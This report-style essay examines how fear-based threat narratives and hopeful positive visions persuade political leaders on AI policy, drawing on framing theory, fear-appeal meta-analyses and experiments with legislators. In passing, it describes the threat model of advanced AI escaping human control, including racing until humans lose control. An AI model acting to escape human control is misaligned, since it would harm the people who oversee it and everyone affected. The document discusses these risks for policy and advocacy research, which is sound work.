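# Threat narratives and positive visions in persuading political leaders on AI

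## What threat narratives and positive visions are, and what counts as success

Threat narratives and positive visions are two ways of arguing for a policy. In a threat narrative, the main reason to act is a harm that will otherwise occur. In a positive vision, the main reason is a good future that the action makes possible. Campaigners have used both on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and climate change, and now use them on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, advocacy groups, some company heads and some politicians want governments to make the most advanced AI systems safe. Some of them argue that such systems could kill everyone. This is called an extinction warning, and it is the starkest kind of threat narrative. Others argue that a country with sound rules will get better medicine, more growth and an industry that people trust.

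The most important audience for threat narratives and positive visions is officeholders, the elected or appointed people with a formal say over policy. Advocates need a durable commitment from them, meaning a law, treaty or institution that officials carry out and that survives when the government changes or the alarm that produced it fades. Applause for a speech doesn't count as success, and neither does an order that the next president cancels.

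### Rewording a fact and stressing a different one

Threat narratives and positive visions are both frames. A frame puts one aspect of an issue first, which changes how people judge the issue without changing the facts. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting parts of reality and making them more noticeable and easier to remember, to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement or suggest a remedy, though a message need not do all four. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and recommended US support for the other side.

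Framing covers two quite different practices. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes equivalency framing, which rewords a single fact, from emphasis framing, which stresses a different aspect of the issue. In the classic test of rewording, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save 200. Of the people who read the options this way, 72% chose the certain one. A second group read the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78%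 chose the gamble.

Emphasis framing gives listeners different considerations, not mathematically equivalent descriptions, so they may have a good reason to change their minds. In one of Druckman's examples, opinion on a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. People also tend to support spending on the poor when they hear that it helps the poor get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes.

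Arguments about AI nearly all use emphasis frames. An equivalency frame would restate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as a nine-in-ten chance of none, and the dispute over AI is not about such rewordings. The disease problem uses an equivalency frame, so it is weaker evidence about these arguments than it might seem. It also doesn't show that fear makes people careful, since the wording about deaths made respondents more willing to gamble. Even rewording can convey extra information. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, points out that a speaker who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, and leaves out the third against, also reveals which side they are on. Emphasis frames make up about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication, but around half of all the frames tested fit only one issue, so a result about health care may not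 hold for AI.

### What "fear or hope" leaves out

Knowing that a message is frightening tells a listener little about the policy it supports. Much depends on who or what the danger is. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' views into three camps:

- Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The danger is a rival who gets there first.
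- Holders of the extinction doctrine expect the technology itself to escape human control.
- Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order. The pessimists among them worry about unemployment, mass manipulation and concentrated wealth, which points to the companies that make and own AI.

The dominance and extinction camps largely agree that superintelligence is coming soon and will be enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it. Two ministers can therefore be equally alarmed about AI while one wants to speed up its development and the other wants to stop it.

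Opponents of caution issue warnings too. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that too much "pessimism" could cause America to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

Messages also differ in whom the action would protect, such as a nation, all of humanity, children or workers. A government trying to protect its nation has reason to work in secret and get ahead of its rivals, but a government trying to protect humanity needs those rivals as partners. Scholars study that choice using the term securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival. Messages about children or workers tend to lead to consumer protection and labour law rather than foreign policy.

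Psychologists use the word "efficacy" for an audience's belief that a remedy to a threat exists, would work and is within their power. A legislator who hears that AI may end the world, but not which bill to vote for, gets very little sense of efficacy.

### Three hard cases

Most real messages mix fear with hope. A rough test of whether a message relies on fear is to remove the harm and see whether the argument still gives a reason to act.

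Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, told Donald Trump that "America must win the AI war" in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement on 21 January 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In the letter behind the advertisement, which Scale AI published, Wang held out the prospect of up to 50 million new jobs by 2030. He asked for more spending on computing power and data, a review of workforce rules, government agencies ready for AI by 2027, cheap energy, and safety rules that would not stifle innovation. But he said the matter was urgent because Chinese models were no longer more than a year behind, as they had been in 2023, and the United States risked "falling and staying behind". Without the argument about China, the letter would be an ordinary request for investment and lighter rules. With it, the letter is a threat narrative in which a rival state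 is the danger, one nation needs protecting and the remedy is concrete. It is also a race narrative, which claims that a country is in a contest for AI that it must win.

"A safe AI industry will lead the world" sums up the case that California's government made for SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as protecting communities while the industry "continues to thrive", and his staff added that 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies are in the state. They mentioned risk, but no particular disaster. This is a positive vision because it gives a reason for the law beyond preventing harm, which is that public trust helps an industry grow. It would become a race narrative if the speaker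 added that rivals will overtake California unless the state hurries. Newsom's version stays hopeful because he treats safety as a means of leading, while someone focused on the race would treat it as a drawback.

The hardest of the three to classify is the statement that ControlAI, a campaign group, asks British parliamentarians to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction, praises specialised AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services, describes superintelligent AI as a danger to "national and global security", and calls on the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. It is mainly an extinction warning, because the case for regulation would stand without the benefits but not without the danger. The benefits still matter because they let a member of parliament sign without being against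 AI.

### The ladder of outcomes

Success with officeholders comes in stages, and six of them make a usable ladder.

| Rung | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Attention | Officeholders know the argument and give it time in a meeting, hearing or debate |
| Public statement | An officeholder backs the aim under their own name |
| Bill | A legislator puts a text before the legislature |
| Law | The text, or a treaty or executive order, takes legal force |
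| Enforcement | Officials check compliance and act on breaches |
| Survival | The commitment outlasts a new government or the end of the alarm |

ControlAI's campaign shows the lower half of the ladder. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group began approaching parliamentarians cold in December 2024 and reported 125 signatories by May 2026. Two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons followed. One signatory, writing for PoliticsHome, has proposed a bill and concedes that it may not deliver an international agreement on its own. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is on the second rung. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI, and promised to pursue the idea through Britain's presidency of the G20, the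 group of major economies. California is higher up because SB 53 is in force and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under it, but that power reaches the enforcement rung only when officials are prepared to use it.

A message can clear one rung and fail at the next because each rung requires more of people, and often involves different people. Signing a statement is easy and doesn't identify who would lose. A bill has to spell out who must do what, so the losers can see that they are affected. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the struggle to change anything on the ground has only just begun once a coalition has passed a law. One of his cases, summarised by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which Congress repealed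 16 months after passing it. Another, described in Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010), is the 1986 Tax Reform Act, which lowered rates for millions of Americans but did not turn enough of them into defenders, and special interests eroded it. *After Enactment* covers every US federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Its data show that later congresses often restructured or ended these programmes, and that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly influenced this. All of this evidence comes from American domestic policy, so it is a weaker guide to treaties.

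President Biden's executive order on AI had legal force, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Sacks defended the decision by pointing to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the same day.

Fear may work better at the bottom of this ladder than at the top. It gets attention quickly but fades, and a law that rests on fear alone may end up with no defenders. Hope may have the opposite problem, because leaders can happily endorse a positive vision and then put off acting on it. Both claims are guesses until evidence supports them.

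### Backlash and racing

A message causes backlash when it lowers support for its own aim or discredits the people who deliver it. Political scientists also use the word for resistance to policies. In a review of the book *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) describes Patashnik's argument that a change to the status quo provokes a sustained counterattack when the people who stand to lose have a motive, the resources and an opening. The American system offers many openings because groups can "shop" for policymakers who will listen.

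SoRelle wonders whether such a broad definition also covers ordinary politics, and the same doubt applies to AI. A company that lobbies against a costly safety bill would probably have done so however the sponsors had argued for it. Calling its campaign a backlash against a warning requires showing that support would have been higher without the warning, which is hard to do outside an experiment.

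Racing means speeding up development and accepting more risk for fear that a rival will build powerful AI first. Unlike a backlash, in which the audience rejects the message, a race starts when the audience believes the part about AI's power but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describes three dangers in acting on it: the other side may win, the contest may start a war, and the competitors may cut safety work until humans lose control of AI.

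Racing to develop AI can look like success because it brings speeches, budgets and sometimes laws. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and, as Transformer notes, calls for the removal of regulatory barriers. People who warned that AI would be immensely powerful could take the plan as a sign that they were heard. But racing doesn't count on the ladder, which includes only commitments to make AI safer.

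### A few hundred people

Moving public opinion means shifting millions of strangers by a few points, whereas passing a law takes a few hundred votes. A majority of the House of Commons is 326 people, whom a campaigner can approach by name. But officeholders are harder to persuade in other respects. They hear from well-funded opponents such as Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which according to Transformer raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Framing issues is also part of their job, and Entman describes politicians as competing with one another and with journalists to do it.

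Many political leaders already have a view of AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by committees in US states, found that policymakers consistently treated AI as a transformative technology with large benefits and with dangers that regulation can fix. They mostly left out the option of slowing or refusing it. Advocates of guardrails can work within this view, but advocates of a halt first have to change it.

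Officeholders' actions also matter more than their beliefs. A citizen in an experiment only has to report an opinion, but a legislator convinced by the same argument still answers to a party, donors and voters, and may vote the other way.

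## What experiments show about fear, hope and a workable remedy

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested whether frightening people changes what they think and do. They call a message that describes the harm of ignoring its advice a fear appeal. An advertisement that warns smokers about lung cancer is one, and so is a threat narrative about AI, although its advice usually concerns a law instead of a habit. Most of the experiments dealt with health, and most of the samples consisted of university students, so the results are a rough guide to how ministers would react. They are useful here because researchers can compare messages that came with a remedy to messages that did not.

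### How people respond to a warning

The extended parallel process model is an account of why some warnings lead to action while others make people turn away. Kim Witte, a communication scholar, proposed it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, then adapted it for officials who have to warn the public about hazards. It has three steps:

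1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it themselves (their susceptibility). If the harm seems minor or remote, they ignore the message and nothing more happens.
2. If the threat seems serious, the listener judges the two parts of efficacy: whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When the message contains nothing about this, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.
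3. The listener weighs the two judgements against each other. While efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger, for instance by using sunscreen. Once the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead. They stop thinking about skin cancer, deny that they are at risk, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

People therefore react more strongly to a greater threat, but efficacy determines whether they act on the warning or turn away from it. Witte's critical point is where threat overtakes efficacy. If people half trust a remedy, a stronger warning leads to more action up to that point and less beyond it. People who are sure of the remedy never reach it. Those who think nothing works reach it at once, so any serious warning drives them away.

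Two of Witte's cases show people stopping at different steps. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. Tests were simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded. People stopped at judging the threat because they assumed that their own radon levels were below average. After the Chernobyl accident, Europeans were already alarmed, and their governments tried to calm them by addressing the threat, with assurances that local reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted information about efficacy, meaning what would protect the public if one happened.

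The model fits politics less well than it fits personal health choices such as using sunscreen. Witte counts angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial and avoidance, but protest may be their only means of getting the danger removed. If protest is instead counted as action against the danger, the model predicts that a campaigner who makes the dangers of AI more vivid but leaves the remedy vague can end up with less action than before.

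### What an average effect of 0.29 amounts to

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the broadest test of fear appeals, is a meta-analysis that pools results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

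The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.29 puts the average person who saw the frightening message at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that person would be at the 50th percentile.

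The same shift adds fewer people when the action is hard. If half of the comparison group would act anyway, about 61% of the frightened group would. If only 5% would act, because the action is difficult or awkward, the share rises to about 9%. Gains like these are useful to a health service that reaches millions of people, but a campaigner who needs forty particular legislators can't count on them.

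Effects also varied around this average and were much larger for some kinds of message and audience than for others. About 85% of the variation between samples reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The table gives several of the averages that Tannenbaum and colleagues report, with the corresponding percentiles on the bell-curve assumption.

| Samples | d | Percentile of the average recipient |
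|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 61st |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 67th |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 58th |
| Message asked for a one-time action | 0.43 | 67th |
| Message asked for a repeated action | 0.21 | 58th |
| University students | 0.34 | 63rd |
| General population | 0.14 | 56th |
| Environment and society topics | 0.24 | 59th |

Studies that included an efficacy statement found effects about twice as large as those that did not. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though the two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. The difference between students and the general population is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the 45 samples most like an electorate showed an effect of 0.14, with a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.29.

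The difference between one-time and repeated actions came from comparing behaviours such as getting vaccinated and exercising. Signing a statement is also a one-time action, whereas enforcing a law takes years of effort by many people. If the comparison carries over, fear would help more with signatures than with enforcement, which fits the guess about the ladder of outcomes in the previous section. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these studies was enforcing anything.

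In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high-fear messages worked about as well as moderate-fear ones (d = −0.05). The content of the threat mattered more. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm had an average effect of 0.23 and did not reliably change behaviour, while those that also stressed the listener's own risk averaged 0.39 and did change it. An extinction warning conveys severity but is weaker on personal risk, since a listener may accept that the world could end without feeling that anything will happen to them.

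In a 1965 experiment in the collection, Powell varied who was in danger. A threat to the listener's family had a large effect in the intended direction (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), and a threat to the listener personally had the opposite of the intended effect (−0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, too few to support firm conclusions.

### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

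Witte's model predicts that people will reject a message that describes a serious threat but offers no believable remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, in which fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, and a weak version, in which they still help, but less. The data supported the weak version, and the researchers concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

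That conclusion means only that no category of message, recommended behaviour or audience had an average effect reliably below zero. Dozens of individual samples had negative effects, some surely by chance. In one experiment, Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The message did worse than the comparison without efficacy statements (d = −0.60) and far better with them (d = 1.40), but each figure comes from only 22 people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a clearer case, in which Nyhan and colleagues tried to reduce parents' reluctance to vaccinate, and pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. A warning can therefore backfire by this report's standard, even if it usually doesn't.

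Other researchers think the 2015 average overstates how well fear appeals work. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, and found six. In them, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear combined with a weak efficacy message produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject.

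*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Kok and colleagues wrote in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and that at least seven published comments followed. The main disagreement is over which studies should count. If intentions and attitudes are accepted as evidence, there are hundreds of samples, with a modest positive average effect. A stricter standard, which requires experiments that measure behaviour and vary the remedy separately, leaves six studies, in which fear has no effect by itself. Advocates of AI policy need officeholders to act, so the stricter standard is closer to their case, although six studies is little evidence.

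Both camps also face a gap in the evidence. Researchers measured whether people felt afraid in only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis. For the rest, they recorded what the message contained and what people later thought or did. Anger or disgust may have caused some of the effects that researchers attribute to fear.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

Including a remedy in a message could mean giving reasons to think the remedy works or reassuring people that they can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, not attitudes.

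Fear appeals had larger average effects when they included evidence that the remedy works (d = 0.35) than when they did not (d = 0.18). Reassurance about the listener's own ability made no measurable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at the 19 comparisons in which an experimenter had deliberately varied efficacy information within a frightening message. Adding the information greatly raised intentions and behaviour (d = 0.79), and messages about the remedy alone did about as well as messages that also included reassurance.

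This is weaker evidence against self-efficacy than it looks. Only one study in the set varied reassurance separately from evidence about the remedy, because researchers nearly always combined the two, following Witte's theory. The reassurances were also fairly thin. One told readers that getting help would be easy and that they only had to talk to someone.

It is still fairly clear that campaigners who describe a danger from AI benefit from explaining why a particular rule would reduce it. Evidence that the remedy works is harder to supply for AI than in any of the health studies, because officials agree on how a vaccine works but not on how to control an AI system more capable than its makers.

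### From health to policy

Most fear appeal research is about health, and the results are weaker for other topics. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages about cancer averaged d = 0.55 and messages about vaccines, disease and weight averaged 0.52. The 11 comparisons on the environment and society averaged 0.06, which would put the average recipient at the 52nd percentile of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for the same kind of topic, but they also counted attitudes, which are easier to change. The effect may nearly disappear because people can act to protect themselves from cancer, but no single person can stop pollution. No single person can stop the threats from AI either.

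Messages also affect actions less than opinions. A 2024 review of 54 articles on vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, by Sato and Takasaki, people got the tetanus vaccine at the same rate whether or not their flipchart contained a fear appeal.

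Experiments on political messages show the same decline. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) pooled 138 experiments on framing in politics. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes, but only small ones when people heard competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. Most experiments present only one side, whereas in a real dispute over an AI bill people usually hear from its opponents within a week.

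*Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, separated concern about a problem from support for a remedy. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults on four issues: high school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution and access to hospitals. Some people read about a problem, described either positively or negatively, for example as the share of Americans with safe drinking water or the share with unsafe water. Others read about a policy, described as either increasing the good outcome or reducing the bad one.

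Negative wording about the problem made people more worried and angrier, and they judged the problem more serious and more deserving of government attention. Negative wording about the policy did not change how much people supported it. The experiments varied the wording of problems and policies separately, so they did not test whether alarm about a problem produces support for a solution. They suggest only that negative descriptions help get an issue onto the agenda and don't help win support for a bill. The experiments also used equivalency frames, which present the same information in positive or negative terms and are rare in arguments about AI.

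There is less research on hope. None of the fear appeal figures shows that fear persuades better than hope, because the comparison groups saw milder messages, neutral ones or none, not hopeful ones. The closest evidence comes from gain-framed health messages, which describe the benefits of doing something instead of the harms of not doing it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 people, in which gain-framed messages about preventing disease were more persuasive than loss-framed ones. But a promise that hand-washing will keep you well is very different from a positive vision of a country with safe AI, because its benefit is personal and arrives within days.

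### Experiments with messages about AI

Some people who worry about bias and misinformation object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in April 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present threats such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The university's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but left them just as alert to present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms.

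This is good evidence against the charge of distraction, at least for readers of headlines. But the experiments measured worry, and people can worry about several things without wanting a law on any of them, so the results can't show which worry would lead to a law.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would get people to act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction), and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

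Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

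The ranking is clear, but forced choice shows only which messages beat the others, not whether any of them would persuade anyone, because there was no group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower the whole theme's score, as a first-person message about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Picking a message as compelling also takes much less effort than ringing a legislator. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues openly for mobilising the public around everyday harms, so the researchers had a stake in the answer. None of this makes the result wrong, and it fits both the fear appeal research, in which messages did better when listeners felt personally at risk, and the Zurich finding that present harms worry people more.

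Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings fail because reminders of death make people defensive, an idea known as terror management theory. This explanation is shakier than the result itself. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals, including that messages mentioning death work better after a delay, and found support for none of them. A simpler explanation, which Trippenbach and colleagues also offer, is that people could imagine losing a job but not the end of the world.

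People in their focus groups cared a great deal about the winning theme, jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. In Witte's terms, they already had a private remedy. A message about jobs that leaves out what a government could do may therefore lead listeners to retrain rather than write to their representative.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) measured support for programmes and policies to prevent harm from AI, which the other two studies did not. FrameWorks, a research organisation that advises advocates on communication, ran three online surveys with 7,867 US adults. It randomly assigned people to read either a short message for at least 30 seconds or nothing, then compared their answers. This design is stronger than a forced choice because the group that read nothing provides a baseline.

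Its subject was narrower, though. All the messages were about how AI works and the bias in it, with comparisons such as AI as an amplifier that turns up the volume of society's prejudices. None covered extinction, national rivalry or the benefits of a safe industry. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. FrameWorks also ran a pilot with 250 people, whose understanding of AI improved after they read a one-sentence definition of it. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

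### From citizens to officeholders

All of these results come from members of the public, and officeholders differ from them in ways that affect each step of Witte's model. People in a health experiment can carry out the remedy themselves, but a legislator can't pass a law alone. Whether legislators feel able to act depends on the party leadership and the number of other votes, which a leaflet can't change. Reassurance about ability added little in the health studies, but for a legislator, the support of colleagues may be the most persuasive fact a campaigner can offer. Researchers have also run framing experiments on politicians themselves, which are a more direct test.

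Officeholders also have more choices than the listener in Witte's model, who either accepts the recommended remedy or turns away from the message. A minister can accept the danger and respond by racing to develop AI, and researchers who measured only worry would count that response as a success.

Public opinion reaches officeholders indirectly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that voters create demand for policy when they care about an issue, and that elites and institutions largely decide when they don't. In their June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as an important problem. By that reasoning, the public's favourite message matters most to campaigners who intend to make AI an election issue. A different message may work for those who approach legislators one at a time. Extinction was the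 least compelling theme for Americans in October 2025, yet British parliamentarians have signed a ControlAI statement based on it.

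## How officeholders respond to framing

Few politicians agree to take part in experiments, so there is little research on how they respond to messages. Most of those who did were ordinary legislators and local councillors. They resemble the people AI campaigners want to reach more than students do, but they are still quite different from a president. Only one of the experiments dealt with AI.

### An email to every state legislator

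In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly sent each legislator one of six versions of an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some versions contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet. Besides the invitation, the control emails contained only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The subject also varied, with some emails covering AI's economic and geopolitical effects and others its social and ethical ones.

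An email experiment with legislators measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control emails, and neutral facts did just as well. Economic and geopolitical messages did no better than ethical ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

The 30% is a relative increase. If ten in a hundred legislators responded to the control email, about thirteen would have responded to a story. A campaigner who is already sending emails could still get that gain with little extra effort.

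The experiment did not compare fear with hope. Schiff and Schiff's two example stories are both warnings, but they support nearly opposite policies. The arrest of an innocent man is a reason to restrict an AI system, while competition with China is usually a reason to build faster. Clicks measure only attention. They don't show whether a legislator will go on to support regulation or faster development, or how the legislator will vote, since someone may open a fact sheet to look for reasons to oppose a bill.

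Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet legislated on AI or if their legislature had more staff and resources. This was a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to most of them, and part of the response may have come from a wish to catch up.

### Stories that persuade voters but not legislators

On childcare, a more familiar issue than AI, a story did worse than no message in a survey experiment with state legislators. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, invited 7,387 legislators to take part in late 2019 and analysed answers from 623. Some read about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children. Others read the same case for public funding without the couple, a combination of the two, or nothing.

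None of the messages reliably changed legislators' support for the policies. Compared with legislators who read nothing, those who read the full story were less willing to work for the policies by raising them with colleagues, introducing them for debate or asking a staffer for a brief. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), so the finding needs replicating. It still counts as a backlash in this report's sense. The same messages had increased support among the general public that autumn, so a campaigner who tested them only on voters would have picked the story.

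Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members already had positions and voting records. Legislators also have to consider budgets, and because they use stories to persuade others, they may be suspicious of stories told to them. If familiarity explains why the results differed from those of the AI emails, stories about AI will work less well as AI bills become routine. Stories may instead get legislators' attention on any issue without winning their support.

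In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He met about 75 of its members. He had briefings ready on 16 real bills, picked four at random for each legislator, and then checked whether the information changed their positions. As the title suggests, the results give a fairly optimistic picture of what expert information can do. A group that briefs legislators about AI could copy the method by choosing at random whom to approach first.

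In another experiment, researchers showed party leaders, ministers and ordinary members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel short summaries of information and asked how likely they were to read the rest. The politicians were more interested in conflicts between politicians than in conflicts between other people, and in problems blamed on politicians than in problems blamed on someone else. Only opposition members found conflict more interesting than agreement. A minister may therefore be more likely to read about AI if the message concerns a political dispute or a minister's own responsibility. But a campaigner who presents AI as a political dispute may turn it into one and lose the other side's votes.

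*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, follows a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. Supporters then argued instead that nobody could see how it worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously, but only after an amendment removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Because the argument and the text changed together, it's unclear which won the votes, but the case does show that supporters who choose a frame with broad appeal can end up with a weaker law.

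### Losses and gambles

Prospect theory, the work of Kahneman and Tversky, is the standard explanation of why people gamble more when a choice is described in terms of deaths. According to Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, its central ideas include reference dependence, which means that people value an outcome as a change from some starting point and not as an absolute level. The theory also holds that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives. The disease problem then works out as follows:

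- **Lives saved.** Saving 200 people for certain feels worth √200, or about 14.1. A one-third chance of saving 600 feels worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2. The certain option looks better.
- **Deaths.** The certain death of 400 people feels as bad as √400, which is 20. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels as bad as ⅔ × √600, or about 16.3. The gamble looks less bad.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017) gave this problem to 154 MPs in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to representative samples of citizens. In a later round, about 380 MPs answered questions about a struggling loan programme and two economic plans. The table gives the estimates from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

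| Choice | MPs | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble, when the options describe lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Take the gamble, when the options describe deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Extend a loan programme that has lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Keep whichever economic plan is presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |

The wording about deaths raised the share of MPs who chose the gamble by 39 percentage points, compared with 35 points among citizens. The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. In Israel the share rose from 53% to 69%, but only 29 Israeli MPs took part, so the increase could be due to chance.

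Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave 440 local politicians in the United States a modified version of the disease problem, and the wording again changed how much risk they would take. Reminding them that they would have to answer to voters made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to be re-elected. A similar reminder had no reliable effect on the MPs, so it isn't clear that public scrutiny makes politicians take more risks.

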